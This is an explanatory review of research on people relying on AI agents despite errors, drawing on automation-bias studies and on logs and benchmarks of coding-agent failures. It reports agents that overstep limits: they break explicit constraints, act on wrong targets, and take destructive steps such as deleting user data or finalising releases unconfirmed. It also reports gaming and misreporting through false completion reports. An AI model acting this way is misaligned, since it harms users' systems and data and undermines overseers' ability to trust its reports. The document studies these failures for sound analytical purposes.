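# Reliance on AI tools for consequential tasks despite errors and misread instructions

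## What counts as an error, a misreading and justified reliance

People and organisations use AI systems for tasks such as changing live software, editing records, judging symptoms and preparing court filings. These tasks are consequential because an error can be hard to undo or can harm people's health, safety, rights, finances or data. The systems make mistakes, and sometimes they do something other than what the user asked. Whether harm follows also depends on people, since someone has to act on the output or let it stand. Research on the subject therefore draws on work by software researchers, who count and classify the systems' errors, and by psychologists and engineers, who study when people follow a machine and when they should. The psychologists' and engineers' work began with aircraft and industrial plants, decades before chatbots.

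### From a request to an action

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, while an agent also acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites.

An office manager at a clinic types, "Move Thursday's appointments to Friday. Don't email the patients yet." She has in mind one of the clinic's three doctors, who is away on Thursday. The model receives her request as text, along with standing instructions from the company that built the agent and a list of available tools, here a calendar and an email account. The request doesn't name the doctor or say what to do if Friday is full. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open what to do, to which object, or how far to go, and most everyday instructions are. The model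 lacks a colleague's knowledge of the office, so it fills the gaps with a reading that is plausible given the text it has.

The model then writes a command for a tool, such as one to change the date of a calendar entry. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text. The model writes the next command, and the loop repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. This message is generated text like the commands, and nothing ensures that it matches what happened in the calendar.

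Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, sorted the failures of agents that write software into kinds that carry over to the clinic with little change:

- **Misreading:** the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request and moves the appointments of all three doctors.
- **Constraint violation:** it breaks a limit that the manager stated explicitly and emails the patients.
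- **Overreach:** it does more than she asked and merges some patient records that look like duplicates.
- **Faulty work:** it attempts the right task and puts two patients in the same slot.
- **False completion report:** it writes that it has moved all 14 appointments when three of the changes failed.

The boundaries between these kinds of failure depend on what the user happened to say. If the manager had never mentioned email, the same messages to the same patients would count as a misreading or as overreach. Some kinds are also easier for her to catch than others. She can find the double booking by checking the calendar, but a false report that the task is complete removes her reason to check. An undetected error is one that nobody catches before it takes effect, and a false report makes this more likely whatever went wrong earlier.

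The model has to fill gaps in what it knows about the situation as well as gaps in the request. For example, it may check only one doctor's calendar and assume that Friday is free. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces 1,184 failed runs by coding agents to the error that decided each one. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. Agents misused information they had more often than they lacked the ability to do the job. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fail.

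### Trust, reliance and how each goes wrong

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, which other people can observe. The manager relies on the agent when she reads its closing message and goes home. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. The manager may doubt the agent and use it anyway because making 14 changes by hand would take all afternoon, or she may trust it and still make a single change herself because that is quicker.

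In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they would rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Distrust of AI expressed in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people will reject its answers.

Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See give examples of both that predate chatbots. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to intervene as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance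 is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends overreliance to include delegating a task that one should have kept. This wider definition suits agents because users delegate tasks to them before there is any output to judge.

Both failures can occur among people using the same system. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could check the answers online. Some checked every answer, wrongly believing the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. Whether they checked depended more on their prior opinion of chatbots than on the answer they were given. Neither habit is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system more where it is more often right.

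### Measuring appropriate reliance

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or doesn't. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are good outcomes, while rejecting right advice is underreliance and following wrong advice is overreliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that counting these outcomes isn't enough to measure how well someone relies on a system. If the user already had the right answer and the advice agreed with it, following the advice doesn't show whether she can tell good advice from bad. They propose having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again.

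Suppose the clinic's manager has to decide whether each of 100 appointments can wait a week, and an assistant advises her. The numbers are invented.

| Her first answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On the simple count she followed right advice 68 times out of 80 and rejected wrong advice 4 times out of 20. But in 50 of those 68 cases she had the answer already. Schemmer and colleagues keep only the cases in which her first answer and the advice differ, and compute two ratios:

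- **Relative AI reliance**, how often she switches to right advice when she was first wrong: 18 / 30 = 60%.
- **Relative self-reliance**, how often she keeps a right first answer against wrong advice: 4 / 10 = 40%.

She accepted wrong advice 16 times, and all 16 count as overreliance in the ordinary sense. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the six cases in which she gave up a right answer, because in the other ten she would have been wrong even without the advice.

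The ratios also determine her final score, which is 50 + 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 72. That is higher than the 60 she scored alone but lower than the assistant's 80. If she had followed all the advice without checking it, she would have scored 80, with relative AI reliance of 100% and relative self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so following all the advice also fails their test, because it only matches the assistant's score. To pass, she could, for example, switch in 27 of the 30 cases and keep her own answer in 4 of the 10, for a score of 81. With an assistant this accurate, she has to judge its advice quite well to score higher on average than she would by always following it. The average also treats all errors alike, even though one of them may affect a patient who can't wait.

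Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw AI advice without an explanation switched to it in 29.59% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their answer in 71.87% of the cases where they had been right and the advice was wrong. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, switching to right advice rose to 38.87%, while resistance to wrong advice barely changed. Underreliance was the bigger failure here. However, the researchers had picked the reviews so that the advice was right only half the time, and participants working alone scored about 55%, only slightly better than chance.

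It is unclear how far such results carry over to working life. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten report relative AI reliance and nine report relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers. The measures also fit agents badly. A manager who delegates the rescheduling never works out her own version first, so she has no first answer to compare. The closest she can come to rejecting bad advice is catching the double booking before Friday.

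Chatbots pose a similar difficulty because their answers can be partly right and a conversation can run to many rounds. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's responses and looked at how far those errors affected the finished work of 77 participants. People who skipped the task description and pasted whole sections tended to let more errors through.

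### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss a problem it didn't flag. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, an AI agent proposes cancelling an appointment as a duplicate, and a manager agrees even though the paper diary beside her shows two different patients. Missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission, as when the agent doesn't flag a double booking and the manager doesn't check for one. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, traces the concept to studies in aviation and healthcare. It cites the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

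The worry behind the definition is older and came from process control, the running of industrial plants by automatic equipment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automation leaves the human operator to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skill to take over when they seldom use it, so on this account a long record of good performance weakens the human check. Bainbridge also noted that a plant installs the automatic system because it outperforms the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

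In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested the idea on 80 students flying simulated flights. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

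They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so excessive trust is a poor explanation for what they did. Yet they still scored better overall than people without the aid, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Automation bias therefore shows that people do worse when the aid fails, which doesn't mean they would do better overall without it.

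*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a comparable result in medicine. In its test, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Whether alerts do more good than harm in practice depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Error rates and the scale of use

Readers can interpret an error rate only if they know its denominator. Suppose the clinic's agent issues 40 commands to move 14 appointments, and one command double-books a patient. The error rate is 2.5% per command, 7% per appointment and 100% per task, since there was only one task. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of actions. Tang and colleagues cite a collection of 6,000 coding sessions (continuous exchanges between a user and an agent) with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If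 each call had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a session of that length would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^59, or about 45%.

Changing the unit of measurement can also shrink the difference between two failure rates. Tang and colleagues report 0.132 failures per user message when developers work with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they work on the command line, where they type instructions into a text window. The editor's rate per message is 2.6 times as high, but its sessions are shorter, with a median of 3 messages against 5 on the command line. At those lengths, the same rates give roughly 0.40 failures per session in the editor and 0.26 on the command line. For unusually long sessions, of 25 messages in the editor and 59 on the command line, the figures are nearly equal, at about 3.3 and 3.0.

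A rule type's share of all failures doesn't show how often agents break that type of rule, because some types are checked more often than others. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of whether coding agents obey the rules they are under, recorded 8,440 failures, 77.1% of them on rules that demand something and 20.8% on rules that forbid something. But it checked demands 27,306 times and prohibitions only 8,443 times. The agents failed 23.8% of the demand checks and 20.8% of the prohibition checks, so they were only slightly better at respecting prohibitions.

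Even a low error rate produces many errors if enough people use the systems. Yazan and colleagues, using 2025 data, found that about 10% of the world's adults used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. OpenAI (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, according to PPC Land (October 2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two user bases overlap to an unknown extent, and neither total separates consequential tasks from casual ones.

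## What 20,574 recorded coding sessions show about misread instructions

Software developers were among the first to give agents real work, and some publish full logs of what they asked for and what the agent did. Researchers can use these logs to measure how often agents misread people in ordinary use, where a request may be half-formed and the person cares about the result. Tang and colleagues published the most detailed count in May 2026.

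### How the researchers counted failures

SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's conversations with an agent as text files, supplied 14,789 of the sessions, dated September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early release of a public collection that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Together, the sessions cover 1,639 repositories, the folders that hold a software project and its history. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and about 8,300 on the command line.

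Tang and colleagues count a failure only if the developer objects to it in a later message. When an agent edits the wrong file, for example, the episode counts if the developer writes that she meant another one, but not if she fixes the file herself and says nothing. With this rule, the researchers don't have to guess what the developer wanted, but they leave out every failure that the developer missed or fixed without comment.

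A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every suspected failure, with quotations from the log, for a total of 29,896 records. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept 16,118 (53.9%). About 42% of the rejected records mostly concerned agent behaviour that the developer hadn't visibly minded. The rest relied on facts the log couldn't show. For example, a record might list a step as skipped when the agent could have carried it out outside the recorded text.

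Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine failures. Annotators also read 30 whole sessions to see what the model had missed, and scored its coverage at 1.77 out of 2. The model's labels are less certain than its count of failures. On a sample of 100 episodes, they matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for the kind of failure, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts themselves agreed on only 65% of the causes before discussing their differences.

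### How often each kind of failure occurred

The 20,574 sessions contained 16,118 failure episodes, or about 0.78 per session. Misreadings occurred in 26.95% of the episodes, or about 0.21 per session. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the published shares and session counts. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

| Kind of failure | Share of episodes | Per 100 sessions | Per 100 editor sessions | Per 100 command-line sessions |
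|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | 30 | 28 | 34 |
| Misreading | 26.95% | 21 | 24 | 17 |
| False completion report or other misreport of its work | 22.58% | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong diagnosis of a technical problem | 11.56% | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Malformed command | 2.87% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the misreadings are plausible. One developer asked whether a page of internet memes could "paginate". The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Another asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. Tang and colleagues label the second case as both misreading and overreach, and 39.29% of all overreach episodes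 have both labels.

Many constraint violations concern how the agent works with the developer. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers required. False completion reports can be very specific. When one developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item, the agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked. In the next message, the developer reported an error from a missing database column.

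Constraint violations make up 49.49% of failures on the command line and 32.26% in editors, but these shares don't show that command-line agents break rules more often, because editor sessions have more failures of all kinds per message. Combining the overall failure rates with the shares gives about 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Command-line sessions have more constraint violations per session because they are longer. A command-line message also tends to request more work, so an equal rate per message would mean fewer failures for the work done on the command line. The two settings also involve different agents and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the interface.

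The same calculation gives about one misreading per 27 messages in editors and one per 80 on the command line. Neither misreadings nor other failures are spread evenly over sessions. A session was more likely to contain a failure if the previous session in the same repository had one (51.9% versus 33.6%). If those two rates held steady, about 41% of sessions would contain at least one failure. Most sessions would then have no recorded objection, and the rest would average almost two failures each.

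### Vague requests and ignored instructions

Tang and colleagues attribute the largest share of episodes, 36.49%, to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. They attribute 15.36% of all episodes, but 44.10% of the misreadings, to underspecified instructions. In another 11.11% of episodes, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project.

That last category accounts for 73.68% of the constraint violations, but it hardly explains them, because saying that an agent broke a rule by failing to follow it only restates the failure. The log showed no cause for 26.85% of episodes. The experts often disagreed about causes, so small differences between the categories mean little.

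Clearer requests could plausibly prevent many misreadings. They would help less when the agent broke a rule, since the developer had usually said what she wanted. Logs can't show how the same agent would have handled a better-worded request. Finding out would take an experiment with deliberately vague instructions.

### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Together, there was about one damaging episode for every 15 sessions. Three-quarters of them affected the code or the task at hand, for example by breaking a working program. On the command line, 7.82% of the damaging episodes reached systems outside the project, compared with 1.60% in editors.

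Five of the 11 worst episodes affected outside systems. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's change to the cloud settings replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer wrote that this had destroyed user data. The agent's later changes would have deleted the store again. Other agents finalised a software release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues label the login case a constraint violation, although they describe a limit that the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. Under a stricter definition of constraint violation, the case would count as a misreading.

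Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, but that figure is uncertain. The model did worst on the severity label. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, they reported that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, a limit that would allow far more than 0.07%. The logs also don't record damage that comes to light after the conversation ends. Developers also have an unusual advantage because they can return to stored earlier versions of their work, whereas a clinic can't take back emails sent to the wrong patients.

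Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution before the log ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The method makes a low rate of self-correction likely, because an episode requires an objection, so errors that an agent repairs before the developer comments on them never enter the data. The figures show that developers did a good deal of correcting and that the logs seldom record whether it worked. Agents did better when the computer returned an error message, correcting 20.21% of the malformed commands themselves among cases with a visible resolution.

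### Failures that drew no objection

All these rates are undercounts because developers sometimes fix errors without mentioning them, and this affects some kinds of failure more than others. A developer who watches an agent break a rule is likely to say so, but she may simply fix a small bug she sees in the editor. The rates also miss any false completion report that the developer believed.

Chatbot logs give a rough idea of how many failures a count based on users' objections can miss. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that had failed, users gave no sign of a problem. Many of those conversations consisted of one request and one reply. Among failed conversations in which the user wrote more than once, 50% showed no sign of a problem. If half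 of the failures in coding sessions also went without comment, the true rate would be about 1.6 per session instead of 0.78. But people who use a chatbot casually may complain less than developers who need working code.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often. Most of their remaining failures were again invisible, but this is weak evidence because each conversation ended with the model's reply, so the user had no chance to object.

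In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) at Meta first read hundreds of sessions that the company's engineers had marked with a "dislike" button, and listed the common failures. They then had a language model look for those failures in about 42,800 runs sampled at random from five weeks of ordinary use, whether or not a developer had objected. The prevalence figures therefore describe normal work at the company, even though the categories came from disliked sessions.

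The model flagged agents for not following instructions in 15.95% of runs and for making unrequested changes in 6.62%. It flagged at least one failure of any kind, including loops and repeated tool misuse, in 29.2% of runs. The category for not following instructions is broader than misreading, because it also covers broken constraints and excessive explanation. The 15.95% figure counts runs with at least one such failure, so it can't be compared directly with the 21 misreadings per 100 sessions.

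Figures based on developers' objections are almost certainly too low, but detecting failures without objections can produce false alarms. The first pass by Tang and colleagues often flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, and a second pass had to remove those records. Nanda and colleagues set a minimum precision of 80% for their detectors, so up to one in five alarms could be false and their figures could be too high in some places.

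Public logs come from people who installed a logging tool and chose to share their work. These people tend to be early adopters, and the logs leave out private projects and most company software. Meta's engineers work on private code with internal tools, and their agents still failed to follow instructions in about one run in six. The problem is therefore probably not limited to people who publish their logs, though Meta's figure can't be taken as the rate for developers in general.

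### Frequent objections in mostly successful sessions

The latest version of SWE-chat, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. Baumann and colleagues found that developers using Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, pushed back on 45.7% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. Yet the researchers report that 87.5% of all sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success.

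Part of the explanation is that pushback covers much more than failure, including messages where a developer supplies a missing fact, changes the scope or decides on a different approach after seeing the first one. The model that labelled the prompts also distinguished pushback from other messages correctly in only 79% of test cases. Tang and colleagues counted only cases with evidence that the agent went wrong, and found about 0.05 failures per message on the command line. Their command-line logs come largely from an earlier release of the same collection, so most of the ninefold difference probably comes from what each team counted.

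The two figures also differ because one describes messages and the other describes whole sessions. A developer can object four times in ten messages and still finish with working code. The agent then gets credit in the rating for a result that depended on the developer's corrections. The agents did little to avoid needing corrections, stopping to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

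Objections can be a sign that someone is using a system well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, compared skilled and unskilled users in about 21,000 chatbot conversations. A failure appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users took on harder tasks and succeeded more often on complex ones. The failure was visible in 59% of the most skilled users' failed conversations, compared with 12% of the least skilled users'. However, a language model judged skill from the same transcripts and treated critical checking as a sign of it, so some of the link between skill and objections comes from the definitions.

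The success scores also need caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that assigned them, was told to reserve scores of 70 and above for sessions that met the user's core goal, so a score of 50 doesn't mean the goal was met. Human raters gave similar scores overall, with 88 of 100 sessions at 50 or more, but they often disagreed on the exact score. The data also omit sessions in which the developer threw everything away, because the logging tool publishes a log only when the developer commits code (saves it to the project's permanent record). Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

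The share of agent-written code that people kept is harder to inflate. In the sessions where the researchers could trace it, 59.4% of that code reached a commit. Developers discarded most of the rest, so they didn't accept everything they were given. Discarded code isn't always a failure, since a first draft can help someone decide what to build.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. The company, which makes Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful, according to a model that read the transcripts. Only 28–33% were successful and contained firm evidence of success, such as a passed test. For novices the figures were 77% and 15%. Many tasks leave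 no such evidence, so the sessions without it did not necessarily fail.

Knowledge of the task mattered most when something went wrong. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and estimated value, but a model inferred each user's expertise from how they wrote and what they checked, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions were going well.

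### Whether failures became rarer

Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per message fell by about 0.00026 per day on Tang and colleagues' trend line, or roughly 0.12 over the 15 months. Some of this fall probably reflects a change in the sample, because command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per message, became more common later in the period. But at the average rates for the two settings, even a complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the overall rate by only 0.08. Something else seems to have improved as well, whether the models, the software around them or the way developers used them. Tang and colleagues can't separate these explanations because the SpecStory logs don't record which model was used.

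Over the same period, constraint violations and false completion reports grew as shares of all failures, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. A kind of failure can grow as a share of the total even as it becomes less common. Suppose agents first commit 10 failures per 100 messages, three of them constraint violations, and later commit five, two of them constraint violations. The share of violations rises from 30% to 40%, but their rate falls from three to two per 100 messages. The published trends for each kind of failure cover only shares, so they don't show whether agents broke rules more or less often.

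The evidence is stronger for the increase in constraint violations than for the increase in false reports. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the share of constraint violations rose significantly in both. The share of false reports rose significantly only when they combined the two groups. False reports make up more of the failures on the command line, so the growing number of command-line sessions could have produced much of that increase.

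Differences between models are similarly uneven. At Meta, Nanda and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of runs, compared with 18.69% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus also made fewer unrequested changes, but it got stuck in loops more often (3.59% of runs compared with 2.18%) and misused tools about as often. Engineers may have given the two models different work, which could account for some of these differences.

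The same team built a monitor that watches an agent and sends it a reminder when it seems to be going wrong. Agents recovered after 90.93% of single reminders, as rated by a model. In a live trial, though, engineers stepped in only 4.2% less often per session. The monitor may have corrected many small problems that engineers would have ignored, and some agents were already recovering before the reminder arrived.

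In SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in the September release. This isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and the mix of agents changed. Developers may also have become less selective. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The rate of pushback stayed roughly level from January to September.

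In those sessions, developers kept more of the agent's code, 65.0% compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed code. Their commits also introduced more security weaknesses, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, one of its rules produced a third of the findings, and the projects may differ in other ways. Still, developers had already accepted the code containing these weaknesses, and a count based on objections would miss any that nobody noticed.

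## A controlled test of vague instructions on live systems

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a request changes what an agent does. They built UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine jobs from software operations (the work of keeping programs running once people use them), such as deleting old files, undoing a release and silencing an alarm. They wrote each job in 32 versions, from precise to very vague, but kept the files, the tools and the right answer the same. Any difference in an agent's behaviour between versions therefore comes from the wording or from chance.

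The jobs were based on documented incidents, known security flaws and software manuals. In one cited case, an agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS during a job meant for a test system.

### From a named branch to "the old one"

The requests vary in three ways. The action can be clear or vague (four levels), the object can be named in full or only loosely described (four levels), and the effects can stay in a contained area or reach shared, live systems (two levels). That gives 32 versions of each job (4 × 4 × 2), or 2,208 requests in total.

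One job is to delete a stale branch, an unneeded separate line of work on a project's code. The wordings below are illustrations, although "the old one" comes from the benchmark.

| How clearly the request names the object | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Full name | Delete the branch "login-test" in the billing project |
| Partial name | Delete the login branch in the billing project |
| Description | Delete the stale test branch |
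| Vague reference | Delete the old one |

Suppose the project has three branches that look old, and a colleague still works on one of them. The first request fits only one branch, while the last fits all three. The request might also make the action vague by using "deal with" instead of "delete". The vaguer levels of the action also add hints that the system is live, so the action scale changes two things at once.

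### Scoring without an AI judge

For every job, the researchers listed the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. A program compared the state of the system before and after the run and checked the command log to determine whether the agent carried out the intended action, whether it acted on a wrong object, and whether it went further than the job required.

Deleting only the right branch is a safe success. Deleting the colleague's branch is a wrong-target action, which corresponds roughly to a misreading. If the agent runs a command that removes every old branch, it has exceeded the scope of the job, but an ordinary test of task completion could count that run as a success because the right branch is gone too.

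The lists contain one correct action per job, so a different but defensible action can count as a failure. The agents worked on isolated computers with permission prompts switched off. They used real versions of the lighter tools and imitations of those too large to install for each run.

### What happened when the object was unclear

Agents overstepped (changed a wrong object, exceeded the scope, or both) in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the product and model. The paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs, but this contradicts its results table. For example, the table lists Anthropic's Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as overstepping in 27.0% of all runs and succeeding safely in 21.4%, so it overstepped in 55.8% of the runs in which it acted (27.0 / (27.0 + 21.4)).

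The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over the other two variations, so the requests in the first row name the object fully but often leave the action vague.

| Wording of the request | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object fully named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Object at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
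| Action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained effects | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Far-reaching effects | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Agents overstepped far more often when the instructions were vague about the object than when they were vague about the action. An agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out what to do with it, but it can't work out which of three old branches the user means. The two kinds of overstepping often occurred together. With the vaguest objects, 75.1% of runs overstepped in one way, 87.0% in the other, and 91.4% in at least one, so 70.7% overstepped in both (75.1 + 87.0 − 91.4). Deleting a colleague's branch can count as both, because the branch is the wrong object and belongs to someone outside the job.

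Agents acted in 59.5% of runs when the object was vague, compared with 70.9% when the request named it fully. The drop was far too small to offset their worse guesses. Multiplying the rates shows that overstepping rose from about 23% of all runs to 54%, while safe successes fell from 48% to 5%.

Agents acted almost as often when the request described far-reaching effects (64.0% of runs) as when it described contained ones (65.5%). This is partly reasonable, because a clear request to change a live system doesn't become less clear when the stakes are high. But the stakes should matter when an agent has to guess. If answering a question takes the user two minutes and repairing a wrong deletion takes an hour, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. If the repair takes a 40-hour week, the threshold falls below 0.1%. The published averages combine clear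 and vague objects, so agents may have been a little more careful when the object was vague, but the small overall difference leaves little room for this.

How often agents exceeded the scope depended heavily on the type of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on jobs such as labelling and assigning tasks, 59.8% on releasing software and directing traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure. The last two types of job use shared controls, where a change meant for one service can affect others. Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure figure only as a trend because it is based on few jobs.

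### How often agents asked instead

When a run ended without any action, a language model classified the agent's last message as a question, a refusal, or a deferral, such as describing a plan without carrying it out. A human reader agreed with 85 of 100 labels and found seven cases unclear. The table gives shares of all runs. The rows add up to less than 100% because some runs fit none of the categories.

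| Product and model | Asked | Deferred | Refused | Overstepped | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.4% | 2.2% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.7% | 2.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

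DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked questions. It would rank first in a test that counted only completed jobs.

The same OpenAI model asked the user questions three times as often in OpenAI's own product, Codex, as in OpenCode, a product that works with models from several companies. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and they recommend that products include a built-in way to ask the user. Overstepping stayed at about 32% despite the extra questions, while deferrals and safe successes fell. Asking more often therefore isn't enough to reduce overstepping unless the agent asks in the runs where it would otherwise guess wrong.

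Agents asked for clarification more often as the object of an instruction became vaguer, which makes sense because "Which branch do you mean?" is easy to ask. The rate didn't rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Claude Code's rate rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of vagueness, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level.

### How far the results apply to ordinary work

These rates aren't estimates of how often agents go wrong in normal use. Only two of the 32 versions fully state both the action and the object, so about 94% of the requests are vague about at least one. Real users can also interrupt an agent or refuse a permission prompt, and the models in the test were small or are no longer current. The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied are a better guide to rates in normal use.

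The experiment isolates a cause that could only be inferred from those logs. With the system unchanged, naming the object less precisely turned mostly safe actions into mostly unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues didn't give the same requests to people, so they can't say how often human operators would guess. But a careful colleague would ask when several objects fit a request and nothing in the system shows which one the user means.

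Agents also guess when the work is less dangerous. *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 404 requests for websites. The requests came from 101 clear specifications, each rewritten in the style of four simulated users: one says very little, one rambles, one talks in moods and metaphors, and one contradicts himself. The agents could question the user at any point, but on average they asked between 0.01 and 0.94 questions per request.

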